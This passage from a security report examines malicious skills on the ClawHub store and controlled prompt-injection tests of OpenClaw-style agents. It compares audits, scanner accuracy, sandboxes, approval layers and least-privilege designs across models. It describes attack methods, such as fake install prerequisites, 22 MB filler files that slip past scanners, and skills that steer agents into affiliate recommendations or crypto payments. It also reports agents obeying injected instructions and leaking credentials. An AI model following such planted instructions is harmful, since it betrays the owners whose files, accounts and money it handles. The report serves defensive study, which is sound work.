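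Other audits found far fewer malicious skills than Koi's. *ClawdPwned* identifies 49 likely malicious skills among 2,556, or 1.9 percent, in a store nearly as large as the one Koi examined. A single account uploaded hundreds of packages within days, so a scan shortly before those uploads or after the clean-up would give a much lower figure than Koi's. *Technical Report* (2026) lists 76 malicious skills that its researchers confirmed by hand. They counted copies separately, so the number of distinct attacks is lower, and they did not have time to review everything their software had flagged, so the total number of malicious skills may be higher.

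*ClawHub Security Signals* (Koc, Rivera and colleagues, 2026), a study by staff of the OpenClaw Foundation and NVIDIA, reports the lowest share of malicious skills. On 31 May, ClawHub's automated review, ClawScan, classed 206 of 67,453 public skills as malicious.

| Date in 2026 | Source | Malicious skills | Skills examined | Share | What the count covers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 February | Koi | 341 | 2,857 | 11.9% | All skills on ClawHub |
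| First week of February | Bitdefender | Not given | Not given | About 17% | Skills the company analysed |
| 5 February | Antiy CERT | 1,184 | Not given | – | All uploads to date, including removed ones |
| 16 February | Koi | 824 | More than 10,700 | At most 7.7% | Continued scans as the store grew |
| 31 May | Koc and colleagues | 206 | 67,453 | 0.3% | Public skills, by ClawHub's own automated verdict |

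These figures do not form a trend in either direction. The number of malicious skills Koi found more than doubled in about two weeks, but their share fell because the store grew even faster. The early figures also reflect the behaviour of very few people. Two accounts uploaded 1,067 of the 1,184 packages Antiy CERT counted, or 90 percent, and one person with an upload script could have moved the rate by several points in a day. The low figure for May covers only the skills that remained after months of removals. A store that deletes malicious skills quickly will look safe in any snapshot, even if some people installed them before they were removed.

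Li and colleagues nevertheless describe a worsening trend. They write that about 12 percent of "the then-10,700 skills" were malicious in February. Elsewhere in the paper, they correctly relate the 12 percent to Koi's first audit, which covered 2,857 skills. Twelve percent of 10,700 would be nearly 1,300 malicious skills, more than any of these audits had found. They compare this rate with a report from April that 36 percent of skills contained prompt injection. They acknowledge that the two assessments used different classifications, but conclude that the risk is growing faster than the store's ability to manage it.

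The 36 percent figure is doubtful in any case. It comes from one of the compilations of statistics that Li and colleagues also use for user numbers. When Koc and colleagues searched the May data for known patterns, they found prompt-injection instructions in 433 skills, or 0.6 percent. Pattern matching misses instructions with unusual wording, so the real number is probably higher, but such misses are unlikely to explain a gap of more than fiftyfold. The compilers may have counted every skill that reads outside text and could pass on an injection. Such skills are a concern, but their developers may not have meant any harm.

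### Malicious and vulnerable skills

Audits should count malicious and vulnerable skills separately because they require different responses. ClawHub should delete a skill that steals keys on purpose, like the weather tool in Koi's audit, but if a skill prints a key in a log through carelessness, its author can fix the skill.

The Hacker News reports an analysis in which 283 of 3,984 skills, or 7.1 percent, had a dangerous flaw that exposed passwords or keys through the model's input and its logs. Koi's second count produced a similar share, 7.7 percent, but it doesn't confirm this result because Koi counted skills that it believed attackers had published to do harm. Adding the two shares would make little sense, since some skills may belong to both groups.

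Academic studies also distinguish vulnerable skills from malicious ones. According to Koc and colleagues, *Agent Skills in the Wild* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) examined 31,132 skills for patterns that indicate vulnerabilities. A second study started from 98,380 skills and confirmed malicious ones by their behaviour. Looking for vulnerability patterns can show how carelessly people write skills, but finding attackers requires evidence of a skill's purpose, which often means running it.

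ClawHub's label "suspicious" falls between the two. On 31 May, 25,504 skills (37.8 percent) had this label, compared with 0.3 percent labelled malicious. Koc and colleagues explain that the label means users should review a skill before trusting it, and that it is not an accusation of abuse against the author. One of the suspicious skills controls Roku television devices and comes from a known OpenClaw maintainer. It performs its stated function, but it can also take commands through Telegram without clear access control, which its description does not properly disclose.

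Even the malicious label covers more than attacks on the person who installs the skill. ClawScan applied it to a browser tool that openly promises to get around CAPTCHAs, the tests websites use to keep out automated visitors. ClawHub has good reason to refuse such a skill, but it would harm websites, not the person who installs it. The 206 malicious verdicts are therefore not a count of skills that attack their users.

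### Screening by VirusTotal and ClawScan

OpenClaw first responded to ClawHavoc by adding a report button. It automatically hides a skill once more than three different users have reported it, and each user can have up to 20 active reports. This helps only if several people notice something is wrong, and many ClawHavoc victims had little reason to suspect a skill until after they had run the malware.

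The project then arranged for VirusTotal, a malware-scanning service owned by Google, to check every skill. The Hacker News reports that ClawHub looks up a fingerprint of each skill in VirusTotal's database and, if it finds no match, uploads the skill for analysis by a language model. According to VirusTotal (2026), the model reads the instructions and any scripts and summarises what the skill does, such as downloading outside code or reading sensitive data, whatever its author claims. ClawHub automatically approves skills that VirusTotal finds harmless, adds a warning to suspicious ones and blocks malicious ones. It also rescans skills every day, in case one that passed earlier has become malicious.

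OpenClaw's maintainers called the screening "not a silver bullet" and warned that a cleverly hidden prompt injection might get through. Simpler attacks also got through. In June, Unit 42 reported that its study of the store from February to May had found five harmful skills that ClawHub had not blocked. Two of them, both published on 17 May, offered help with TradingView, a site for market charts. They used the same kind of false prerequisite as ClawHavoc, more than three months after Koi had described it, and delivered malware that steals data from Macs. ClawHub's automated check passed one of them and had no verdict on the other.

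A third skill hid its malicious command in a file with 22 megabytes of filler, because many scanners skip very large files. The security company JFrog had disclosed this skill in March, but people could still download it in mid-May, so the failure was one of response as well as detection.

The last two skills contained no conventional malware. One gave advice on brokers, banks and cryptocurrency exchanges, and told the agent to recommend products through links that earned the skill's author a commission. The agent fetched the product list from the author's website each time, so the author could change the recommendations after installation, and an inspection before publication could not have revealed those changes. The other directed agents to pay cryptocurrency into its operator's wallet for the launch of a new token, a scheme Unit 42 considers a fraud on later buyers. Unlike ClawHavoc,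 both schemes depended on an agent that could give advice or spend money for its owner.

OpenClaw deleted all five skills and banned the accounts after Unit 42 reported them. Unit 42 does not say how many skills it examined, so its findings show that screening could fail but not how often. Unit 42 is part of Palo Alto Networks, which sells protection against such skills, including software from Koi.

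On 1 June ClawHub announced that NVIDIA would help screen skills. NVIDIA's scanner, SkillSpector, looks for instructions and permissions that could be dangerous when an agent uses them, even if the skill contains no malware. ClawScan combines SkillSpector's results with those of VirusTotal and a search for risky patterns, and a language model then gives the verdict. Each skill also has a card documenting what it does. Koc and colleagues describe digital signatures for skills as a proposal that ClawHub had not yet implemented.

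The two scanners flag different kinds of skills. Of the 206 skills that ClawScan judged malicious, VirusTotal flagged 150 and SkillSpector flagged 14. Of the skills it judged suspicious, SkillSpector flagged 75.3 percent and VirusTotal 12.7 percent. This comparison makes both scanners look slightly better than they are, because ClawScan considers their results when it reaches a verdict. Still, it suggests that SkillSpector, NVIDIA's scanner, mainly helps with skills that have too much access or disclose too little, and adds little protection against another attack like ClawHavoc.

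### Growth faster than review

ClawHub grew from fewer than 2,000 skills in January to nearly 50,000 by the time Tencent scanned it in April, according to the company's *We Scanned 50,000 Skills* (2026). In *After the Party*, Xiong and Zhang (2026) put the number of listings at 33,399 in late March and 65,175 on 22 June, an increase of 95 percent in 91 days. Their later download had overwritten most of the March records, so they reconstructed the March number from the remaining records and the creation dates of skills still listed in June. They tried four ways of deciding which records belonged to the same skill, and all four gave nearly the same growth.

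Growth was slowing by the end of this period. Authors created 63 percent of the June listings in March and April, and far fewer in May. Koc and colleagues' count for 31 May is slightly higher than Xiong and Zhang's for 22 June, so ClawHub may have removed more skills than it gained between those dates, or the two teams may have counted differently.

Few people appear to have reviewed the new skills publicly. In June, 77.86 percent of listings had neither a star nor a comment, and only 1.72 percent had a comment. Almost all listings named an owner and had at least one automated review result. Someone choosing a skill could therefore usually see who had published it and the result of an automated scan, but not whether anyone else had tried it.

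Xiong and Zhang wrote twelve rules for detecting privileged actions, such as running commands, contacting the network and using passwords, and applied them to the 64,324 skills whose text they could read. They found signs of privileged actions in 85.06 percent of these skills. Some 58 percent had signs of running commands and 57 percent of network access, but only 1.6 percent had signs of destructive actions.

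These figures describe what the text mentions, not what the agent will do. Nearly all the matches came from text patterns such as web addresses and blocks of commands, so a skill that links to a help page could count as showing signs of network access. Xiong and Zhang had not yet checked the rules against a separate sample labelled by people. The 85 percent is best read as an upper estimate of how many skills need some privilege, though the true figure could be higher if the rules miss some actions. Many of these skills need privileges to work. A bookkeeping skill, for example, has to write files.

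Xiong and Zhang call the combination of widespread privilege and scarce feedback a "reviewability gap". They do not claim that neglected skills are more dangerous. Skills with at least one comment matched more of the twelve rules on average (2.92) than skills without stars or comments (2.32), perhaps because people comment more on skills that do more.

Download counts are a poor substitute for reviews. By June, the listings had 62.3 million downloads, and the most popular tenth accounted for 47 percent of them. But the less popular half averaged about 360 downloads each, which seems high for skills that mostly have no stars or comments. Scanners and other automated programs probably account for some of these downloads. Li and colleagues reported only 2 million installations in April, although Xiong and Zhang say that ClawHub's installation figures are too low. The 14,285 downloads of 60 malicious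 packages that Antiy CERT found still online are therefore not a count of victims, particularly since the attackers had inflated such figures.

Xiong and Zhang also tested whether seven simple features, including downloads, stars and scripts, could predict which skills would still be on ClawHub in a later snapshot. None had a stable relationship with staying listed. In the March data, skills that stayed tended to have fewer downloads than those that did not, while in the June data they tended to have more. Among the June listings created before the March cutoff, skills that stayed again tended to have fewer. Staying listed does not mean that a skill is safe, so these results do not directly test a safety score. They are still a good reason not to base one on popularity, even if nobody manipulates it.

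### Scanners against human judgment

With so few public reviews, owners depend heavily on automated scanners. Xiong and Zhang compared three: VirusTotal, a search for risky patterns and a scanner that uses a language model. The three disagreed on 23,702 (38 percent) of the 61,990 skills for which they all gave a definite result. While 24,148 skills were flagged by at least one scanner, only 446 were flagged by all three. The language-model scanner labelled nearly all the skills it flagged "suspicious" and only one "malicious". The disagreement is therefore mostly about which skills deserve caution, and it does not mean that 23,702 skills might be malware.

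To find out which scanner was right, Xiong and Zhang needed people to judge exactly the files that the scanners had seen. They had a complete archive of skill files from 20 March, so they kept only skills whose current version was in that archive with every file unchanged. This left 276 of the 61,990. From these they drew 80 skills that at least one scanner had flagged and 100 that none had. Two annotators with five and seven years of experience judged the skills separately, without seeing the scanners' results, and then discussed their disagreements. They decided that 69 of the 180 skills deserved a flag.

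Xiong and Zhang weighted the results to represent the pool of 276. The language-model scanner flagged 61.06 percent of the skills the annotators would have flagged (its sensitivity) and correctly left alone 81.28 percent of the acceptable skills (its specificity). The pattern search had a sensitivity of only 21.67 percent but a specificity of 95.38 percent. VirusTotal had a sensitivity of 25.11 percent and a specificity of 84.54 percent. The annotators would have flagged about 24 percent of the skills that no scanner had flagged.

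Suppose that 50 of 1,000 new skills should be flagged and that the language-model scanner performs as it did in the pool. It would find about 31 of the 50 and wrongly flag about 178 of the 950 acceptable skills. A reviewer would have to read 209 flagged skills to find the 31. Only about 15 percent of the flags would be correct, compared with 67 percent in the pool, because nearly 40 percent of the skills in the pool should have been flagged. The pattern search would wrongly flag only about 44 of the 1,000 skills, but it would find just 11 of the 50. A store that used it to block skills would get fewer complaints from authors but miss most of the problems.

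None of these rates applies to ClawHub as a whole. The pool contains less than half a percent of the skills that all three scanners covered, and it excludes skills published or updated after 20 March. It also excludes skills that ClawHub had removed by June, which probably include most of the known malware. The annotators flagged any definite concern that warranted human review, including privacy and financial risks, whereas VirusTotal looks mainly for malware, which partly explains its low sensitivity. A fair test of malware detection would require a sample with enough confirmed malicious skills, including some that were new to the scanners.

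### The case for an open store

An open store lets someone with an unusual need write a skill and share it the same day, without first persuading a company to review it. Because skills are mostly readable text, outsiders can also inspect them. Koi, Antiy CERT and several academic teams could audit ClawHub without the project's permission, and Koi published its findings within days of the main wave of uploads.

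Having a person review every skill would have required a large staff during the boom. In March, authors created 26,229 of the skills that were still listed in June, or about 850 a day. At 15 minutes per skill, ClawHub would have needed about 26 people reviewing for eight hours every day of the month. A large company could have managed this, but a volunteer project could hardly have done so. Reviewers could have started with skills that run commands or require another program.

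Li and colleagues contrast ClawHub with Apple's App Store, saying that Apple's central review greatly reduces the risk but also limits developers. They give no malware rates for either store, so the comparison does not show how much safer Apple's approach would make ClawHub. Antiy CERT, which has helped design checks for Chinese phone makers' app stores, describes review as a long contest with attackers, using automated analysis, spot checks and user reports. Koc and colleagues cite a study of more than 90,000 skills for Alexa, Amazon's voice assistant. It found that the store's vetting was weak and that developers could change the software behind a skill after approval. The financial adviser skill that Unit 42 found on ClawHub used a similar gap.

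Other safeguards would leave the store open to everyone. If ClawHub had limited each new account to ten skills, the twelve accounts in Antiy CERT's count could have published only 74 of their 1,184 packages. The attackers could have opened more accounts, but they would have needed at least 119, each a week old, to publish every package. Most honest authors would probably never have noticed the limit. The store could also have held back skills from new publishers until they had been scanned, or required a human check for any skill that asks users to install something from elsewhere. Much of ClawHavoc's scale therefore came from how little effort one person needed to publish hundreds of copies, which is easier to change than the principle that anyone may contribute.

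The argument for openness also depends on outsiders being able to inspect the store, which became harder during 2026. Xiong and Zhang report that the public archive of skill files became inaccessible between March and June and was still so on 19 July. ClawHub also stopped showing the text of comments and showed only their number. Researchers can still download individual skills, but without the archive they will find it harder to establish what a deleted skill contained or how long it was available.

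## Controlled attacks on test agents

Researchers can set up their own agent and attack it many times to measure how often attacks succeed and how much the agent's permissions matter when they do. A malicious skill or an unrepaired flaw shows only that an attacker has an opportunity. To isolate the effect of system access, researchers have to keep the model and the attacks the same and change only the agent's permissions. Few have done so, probably because switching models takes one change in the settings, while changing permissions can mean rebuilding part of the agent.

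### The same models on three platforms

In *Understanding and Evaluating Claw-like Agent Security Through a Computer-Systems Lens*, Niu, Qu and colleagues (2026) wrote 406 attack tasks, called SafeClawArena, and ran them on OpenClaw and two of its derivatives, each with the same five models. One derivative, NVIDIA's NemoClaw, separates the gateway from the process that runs the agent's tools. The other, SeClaw, has many more restrictions. It runs the agent in a sandbox, audits skills and stored memory, limits what a skill may do, and checks incoming and outgoing data.

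Each task ran in a new container with a working copy of the platform and a folder of project files. The researchers marked the passwords and keys in the folder so that a program could recognise them in any of nine kinds of output, such as messages and logs. A simulated user then made an ordinary request. In 100 tasks the attack came from a malicious skill, and in another 100 it came from a prompt injection in a document the user wanted the agent to read. In 60 more, the attack tampered with the agent's memory or settings. The other 146 tested whether passwords leaked while the agent worked. The table gives the share of all 406 attacks that succeeded.

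| Model | OpenClaw | NemoClaw | SeClaw |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex | 67.2% | 68.5% | 29.6% |
| GPT-5.4 | 69.7% | 69.7% | 21.9% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 58.4% | 55.2% | 52.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 50.2% | 45.1% | 49.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 21.9% | 20.2% | 20.9% |

With GPT-5.4, moving from OpenClaw to SeClaw cut the attack success rate from 69.7 to 21.9 percent. Staying on OpenClaw but switching to Claude Opus 4.6 also cut it to 21.9 percent. Making both changes lowered it only slightly further, to 20.9 percent. With the Gemini models, SeClaw made little difference to the overall rate.

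Opus 4.6 fell for 89 attacks on OpenClaw and 85 on SeClaw, but the mix of attacks was different. Malicious skills succeeded 54 times on OpenClaw and only 18 times on SeClaw, while successes of the other kinds rose from 35 to 67. Prompt injections also succeeded more often against Gemini 3.1 Pro on SeClaw (71 percent) than on OpenClaw (58 percent). Niu and colleagues suggest that SeClaw changed where leaks occurred. On OpenClaw, the model wrote notifications as free text and could leave out a password, whereas on SeClaw it filled in a form with required fields. This explanation fits password leaks better than prompt injections, where the test mostly checked whether the agent had done something other than what the user asked.

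Attacks can also succeed more often but do less damage. On the password tasks, attacks on Opus 4.6 succeeded 8.2 percent of the time on OpenClaw and 17.1 percent on SeClaw. But the researchers also scored each task by the importance of what leaked, with 1 meaning that nothing did, and SeClaw scored 0.94 compared with OpenClaw's 0.67. An owner would probably prefer SeClaw here.

Privilege had its clearest effect on attacks through plugins, which are code that a skill can include and that the gateway loads into its own process. Malicious plugins succeeded every time on OpenClaw and NemoClaw, whichever model was used, and never on SeClaw, which refuses to load plugins that come with skills. A better model could not have stopped these attacks, because the plugin code is not part of the model's input. If each of the five kinds of skill attack had 20 tasks, as at least one did, refusing to load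 these plugins accounts for 20 of the 53 skill attacks that SeClaw prevented with GPT-5.4.

In exchange for this protection, SeClaw's owners cannot use any skill that needs such a plugin. They can also change fewer settings, which by itself ruled out six of the ten attacks on the agent's configuration. Niu and colleagues acknowledge that much of SeClaw's advantage comes from missing features, but they did not measure how many ordinary tasks each platform could complete. They also did not change one permission at a time, since SeClaw differs from OpenClaw in many ways. All three platforms date from about March 2026, before most of the repairs OpenClaw made over the following months.

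Among SeClaw's active defences, restricting what skills may do worked better than trying to recognise malicious text. Each defence was compared with OpenClaw on the attacks it was meant to stop, averaged over the five models. Restricting skills' privileges lowered the attack success rate by 28 percentage points, checking outgoing data by 12 and filtering hostile input by 6. Checking the agent's memory had almost no effect.

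*A Systematic Security Evaluation of OpenClaw and Its Variants* (2026) also found extensions easier to exploit than incoming text. Attacks on QClaw, another member of the OpenClaw family, succeeded in 27 of 53 cases (51 percent) at the input stage and in 69 percent of cases involving extensions. In SafeClawArena, the average success rates against OpenClaw were 54 percent for prompt injection and 68 percent for malicious skills. The two studies group attacks differently, so the close match is partly luck, but both support Li and colleagues' concern about combining an open store with broad access.

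### An approval layer without people

Shan, Xin and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Let the Claw Grip Your Hand*, tested OpenClaw, otherwise unchanged, with and without a layer that inspects each command before it runs. The layer lets through commands on a list of safe ones, checks the rest for known signs of danger and holds risky commands until a person approves them. They ran 47 attack scenarios, each up to three conversation turns long, with six models. The scenarios included disguised commands, prompt injection, tampering with ordinary tools and attempts to gain extra privileges. They measured the share of scenarios that the agent refused or the defences blocked.

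Without the layer, this share ranged from 17 percent with DeepSeek V3.2 to 83 percent with Claude Opus 4.6. With it, the range was 19 to 91.5 percent. GPT-5.3 Codex gained the most, from 49 to 66 percent, but four of the six models gained only one or two scenarios each. Across all six models, 156 of the 282 attacks got through without the layer, and the layer stopped 18 of those, or about 12 percent. Models can behave differently from run to run, so chance may explain some of this small gain.

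With DeepSeek, the layer caught just one of 39 attacks. It judges each command separately, so it can miss an attack split into harmless-looking steps. It also relies largely on patterns in the text of a command, the weakness that advisories had revealed in OpenClaw's own rules. *Security Engineering of OpenClaw* (2026) found a similarly modest benefit from hardening. Under identical attacks, hardening lowered attack success by 10 percentage points and the agent's tendency to gain extra privileges by smaller amounts.

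The layer is meant to involve a person, but the experiment had no real users deciding what to approve. Depending on how careful or busy they were, owners might have stopped more attacks or approved some that the layer had held. Shan and colleagues also did not test harmless tasks, so they could not measure how often the strict setting would interrupt ordinary work such as filing receipts. They expected some delay and called it a deliberate trade-off.

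### What a sandbox protects

A sandbox can block an attack without detecting it, which an approval layer cannot do. If the owner runs the agent in a container and shares only the expenses folder with it, an injected command to open the tax folder fails because the container has no such folder. The owner can then let the agent work with fewer approval prompts.

The agent also can't do tasks that need anything outside the container. It cannot compare the receipt with last year's tax return until the owner shares that too, and each addition exposes more data to injected instructions. A sandbox also doesn't limit the agent's permissions in online accounts. If the agent can send mail from inside the container, it still has all three parts of the lethal trifecta, and an attacker can make it email the contents of the expenses folder to a stranger.

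This helps explain why NemoClaw reduced successful attacks so little in SafeClawArena. Averaged over the five models, attacks succeeded 51.7 percent of the time on NemoClaw and 53.5 percent on OpenClaw. Niu and colleagues conclude that a coarse sandbox contributes little unless it also checks individual operations. That is fair for the attacks they ran, but they had placed the marked passwords in the agent's own working folder, where the agent could read them legitimately. Like OpenSSH's separation, a barrier around the agent doesn't protect what the agent can already access. It protects files on the other side, such as family photographs or the browser's saved passwords, and the test hardly measured that protection.

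Shan and colleagues judge sandboxes much more harshly, but their conclusion does not hold up well. They report that OpenClaw and its models defended against only 17 percent of "sandbox escape" attacks, and they call this the most critical vulnerability. However, their sandbox was just a folder that the agent had been told to work in. In the tests without the approval layer, the researchers recorded attempts to read files elsewhere but did not block them, so nothing confined the agent to the folder. The low figure shows that models will usually fetch a file outside their folder when asked. It does not measure the security of containers, which Shan and colleagues themselves recommend.

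### Fewer tools and narrower credentials

Developers can also restrict the agent's tools. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) divides least privilege into several levels, which the receipt errand illustrates. The agent would see the mail and file tools but not the banking tool. It could use the file tool only when the current step required it, and only to write to the expenses folder. The mail tool would return one message, with any sensitive details removed. A second agent that helped with the filing would get only the access its part of the job required.

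Narrow credentials also limit what an agent can do in online accounts. If its key permits reading mail but not sending it, the agent can't send mail even when the model goes wrong, because the mail service blocks the attempt. But the agent also can't answer legitimate mail, such as a message from the owner's landlord, and the owner may have to manage several keys instead of one.

Iyer (2026), in *Capability Minimization as a Safety Primitive*, tested whether hiding tools is enough to protect an agent. Her system shows the model high-risk tools, such as those that send messages, transfer money or delete records, only when the current step needs them and the user has authorised their use. On her own benchmark, this stopped every injected call to a high-risk tool, and the agent could still complete tasks the user had authorised. However, the experiment assumed that the system had a trustworthy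 record of what the user had authorised. Producing that record is most of the difficulty when a request is as vague as "sort out my inbox".

*Least-Privilege Auditing of Agent Tool Calls with Intent Graphs and Reasoning-Guided Escalation* (2026) provides the best measurement of the drawbacks of limiting an agent's tools. It uses AgentDojo, a public test bed with 97 everyday tasks in areas such as office work, travel and banking, and 629 attempts to disrupt them by prompt injection. Before the agent starts, a model given only the user's request and the list of available tools determines which tools the task needs and what the agent may do with them. The system then checks the agent's actions against these limits, except for lookups of the user's own data, because the harm comes when the agent changes something or sends data out.

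On 76 tasks reserved for the final test, the system let 4.3 percent of attacks succeed but also blocked 8.8 percent of harmless tasks. A simpler defence, in which a language model only selects the tools for the task beforehand, let 6.5 percent of attacks succeed and blocked no additional harmless tasks. Selecting the tools seems to provide most of the benefit, while detailed rules on how to use them add a little security but cause most of the inconvenience.

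The researchers calculated these percentages from records of past agent runs by working out which actions the system would have stopped. Such replays can't show whether a live agent would have found another way to finish the task after a refusal, or whether an attacker would have found another way in. In a small live pilot with a current agent, no attack succeeded even without a defence. This is good news about the model, but AgentDojo's standard attacks may no longer be hard enough to reveal differences between defences.

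### Keeping untrusted text away from decisions

Limiting an agent's tools still leaves one model both reading strangers' mail and choosing what to do. Some newer designs separate the two jobs. In CaMeL, published in 2025, one model sees only the user's request and writes a short program to carry it out. A second model reads the mail and other outside content but has no tools. Ordinary software runs the program, tracks where each piece of data came from and applies rules on where the data may go.

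For the receipt, the first model would write a program that finds the shop's email, uses the second model to extract the date and the amount, and saves the attachment under that date. An instruction hidden in the email reaches only the second model. That model might return a wrong date, but it can't make the program forward the tax folder, because the program has no step that does so.

With this separation, the agent cannot do tasks whose steps depend on the contents of the mail, such as sorting out an inbox, unless the program already allows for each case. Someone also has to write the rules on where data may go, and a rule that is too strict will block legitimate tasks. The separation does not guarantee correct answers either, since a forged receipt can still put a false amount in the year's expenses.

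*SecureClaw* (2026), a different system from SeClaw, applies related ideas. It checks actions at a boundary before they take effect, and its components exchange reference numbers instead of the data itself, so that private text does not spread through the system. Of AgentDojo's 629 attacks, 4 succeeded against SecureClaw and 15 against DRIFT, a rival defence. On another test, data leaked in 16 of 496 cases with SecureClaw and 358 with DRIFT. When SecureClaw refuses an action, the agent can look for a permitted alternative, which recovers a substantial part of the work that refusals would otherwise prevent.

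The AgentDojo result shows that architecture can reduce prompt injection to a very low level on a fixed set of attacks. The comparison with DRIFT is less informative, partly because SecureClaw's developers ran it themselves. On a third test, SecureClaw stopped all 2,000 attacks while DRIFT failed against 1,755, and a gap that large suggests that DRIFT was built for a different kind of attack.

Filters that look for hostile text are easier to add than any of these designs, but they can leave many more tasks unfinished. Help Net Security's *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection* (2026) describes a test of PromptGuard, which discards any email or document it flags, along with any information the agent needed from it. Under one kind of attack, PromptGuard blocked most injections, but the agent completed the user's task only 16.19 percent of the time.

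### How well current models resist

Developers now publish prompt injection results when they release a model. Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes figures from a test by the security company Gray Swan. An attacker with 15 attempts had a 2.0 percent chance of succeeding against Claude Opus 5 and a 5.5 percent chance against its predecessor, Opus 4.8. The chance was 16.5 percent against Meta's Muse Spark and 20.0 percent against OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, barely lower than the 20.8 percent against GPT-5.5.

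OpenAI's own figures for GPT-5.6 Sol look much better. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that in August, 3.77 percent of attacks hidden in outside content succeeded against it. This is consistent with the 20 percent, because OpenAI counted individual attempts in its own tests, while Gray Swan gave the attacker 15 attempts. A buyer therefore can't compare two companies' percentages without knowing how many attempts each one allowed. In October, OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Sol resisted 97.13 percent of such attacks, so slightly under 3 percent succeeded (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). If the tests were the same, that is a modest improvement.

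More capable models are not always more resistant to attacks. In OpenAI's August figures, attacks succeeded less often against two other GPT-5.6 models, Terra (3.32 percent) and Luna (2.94 percent), than against Sol. Anthropic's Mythos 5 did slightly worse than Opus 5 in Gray Swan's test, with 2.6 percent. Following instructions well was also a disadvantage in one SafeClawArena case. When a user asked the agent to run a helper script that came with a malicious skill, Opus 4.6 ran it in 8 of 20 tasks where GPT-5.4 declined.

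Gray Swan's Frontier Hazard Tracker, which Gray Swan says it funds itself, provides more recent and more independent figures. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* reports that attackers with 15 attempts succeeded 2.3 percent of the time against Google's Gemini 4 Argon and 2.5 percent against Gemini 4 Carbon, with slightly higher rates for Anthropic's models. Attackers succeeded 94.3 percent of the time against NVIDIA's Nemotron 3.5 Super VL, whose weights anyone can download. Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* reports a rate of 64.7 percent for Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro.

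Better models have therefore made it safer to give agents broad permissions, but only for owners who use the models most resistant to injected text. OpenClaw works with almost any model. An owner who runs an open-weight model at home to keep companies from seeing their mail may be giving up most of this protection, and the chat window would not show it.

Some of the best published results may also depend on safeguards outside the model. VentureBeat reported that attackers hijacked Anthropic's Opus 4.8 browser agent 31 percent of the time before its safeguards engaged. For Opus 5, The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports no successful attacks in 129 browser scenarios and describes the result as resistance in Anthropic's own software. Someone who connects the same model to OpenClaw may not get the same safeguards.

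### Attackers who keep trying

The success rate of a single attempt understates what a determined attacker can achieve. In a November 2025 Gray Swan test that used especially strong attacks, attackers succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 4.7 percent of cases with one attempt, 33.6 percent with ten and 63 percent with a hundred, according to The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals*. Treating the attempts as independent would overstate the danger, predicting about 99 percent success after a hundred, because some situations evidently remained hard to exploit however often the attacker tried. But 63 percent is still far too high for an agent that can read its owner's files.

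Dziemian (2026) reports in *Your AI Agent Can Be Compromised. You'd Never Know* that 464 people in a public contest made more than 272,000 attacks on 13 leading models, trying to hijack an agent without its user noticing. Attacks succeeded against every model at least some of the time. The paper on the contest, by Dziemian, Lin and colleagues (2026), has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, so the companies whose models failed do not appear to dispute the results.

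Software can also search for successful attacks. *VeriGrey* (Zhang, Kang and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that varies an attack automatically and uses the agent's sequence of actions to decide which variants to develop further. Starting from ten malicious skills, the tool found working versions of all ten against an OpenClaw agent with Kimi K2.5 and of nine against one with Opus 4.6. In SafeClawArena, 54 percent of the fixed skill attacks succeeded against Opus 4.6. Ten skills is a small sample and the two tests used different skills, but one would expect a higher success rate when an attacker can revise failed attempts.

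Training a model on more attacks does not necessarily help against new ones. Researchers at the University of Waterloo, Zhejiang University and KTH Royal Institute of Technology used two automated tools to attack a small model and retrained it on the attacks that succeeded, Help Net Security reports. Unfamiliar attacks then succeeded in as many as 19 of 40 difficult tasks against the version trained on 7,132 attacks, but in at most 11 against the version trained on 4,282. The larger collection probably contained many rewordings of the same few tricks.

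The same researchers then rewarded the attack tool for finding different techniques, and trained the agent to check before each action whether it served the user's request. Standard attacks in the AgentDojo benchmark succeeded against the trained agent less than 0.5 percent of the time, but attackers who revised their text about 250 times succeeded on up to 10 percent of the 40 difficult tasks. The training did not make the agent noticeably more cautious on harmless tasks. It completed about 63 of 97, compared with 60 before.

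On its own, a low success rate for fixed attacks should therefore count as weak evidence of security. *The safety number that was zero until someone tried* (Heaton, 2026) describes a commissioned test of the coding agent Claude Code in which none of 720 attempts succeeded. The security researcher Johann Rehberger then reported success rates of 60 to 80 percent for a targeted attack on a small sample.

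### Less access or less use

The argument about system access depends on whether developers can remove enough of it to improve security while keeping the agent useful. The strongest evidence that they can is from AgentDojo, where simple tool selection left attackers with a success rate of 6.5 percent and did not reduce the number of harmless tasks the agent completed. This suggests that an agent often has tools it does not need for its current task, as phone apps had permissions they did not need. The owner loses nothing when those tools are removed, because the system can make a new selection for the next task.

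SafeClawArena provides the strongest evidence on the other side. SeClaw removed features that some owners want and added many defences, yet about one in five attacks still succeeded with GPT-5.4 and Opus 4.6, and about half succeeded with the Gemini models. Restricting one part of the agent sometimes made another part leak. If an agent that has already lost some usefulness still fails this often, further restrictions would have to limit its access to the files and accounts that make it useful.

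These results conflict less than they seem to, because the agents were given different work. An AgentDojo task states what the user wants clearly enough for a model to list the necessary tools. AgentDojo also lacks many of the things that make OpenClaw risky, such as a skill store, memory that lasts between sessions and settings that the agent can change. SafeClawArena has all of these, but it does not test whether the agents still completed ordinary work. Access can probably be cut a long way for well-defined errands with little loss of usefulness. These studies do not show that the same is true for an agent that looks after an inbox for months and decides for itself what needs doing.

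Researchers could settle much of this by giving one OpenClaw agent the SafeClawArena attacks and a few hundred ordinary errands, then removing one permission at a time. Plugins would be good to test first, since removing them stopped a whole class of attacks. If few skills need plugins, most owners would never notice the change. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* recommends measuring wrongly refused requests, delay and the burden on users as well as the attacks prevented, but notes that the field has not agreed on how to do so.

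### How often attackers try

Experiments of this kind cannot measure how many of the messages and pages an agent reads in real use contain an attack, which owners need to know. Researchers decide how many attacks an agent meets in a test, and in most of these tests every run contained one. TechRepublic points out that OpenAI's percentages describe success in its test environments, not the probability of a real breach.

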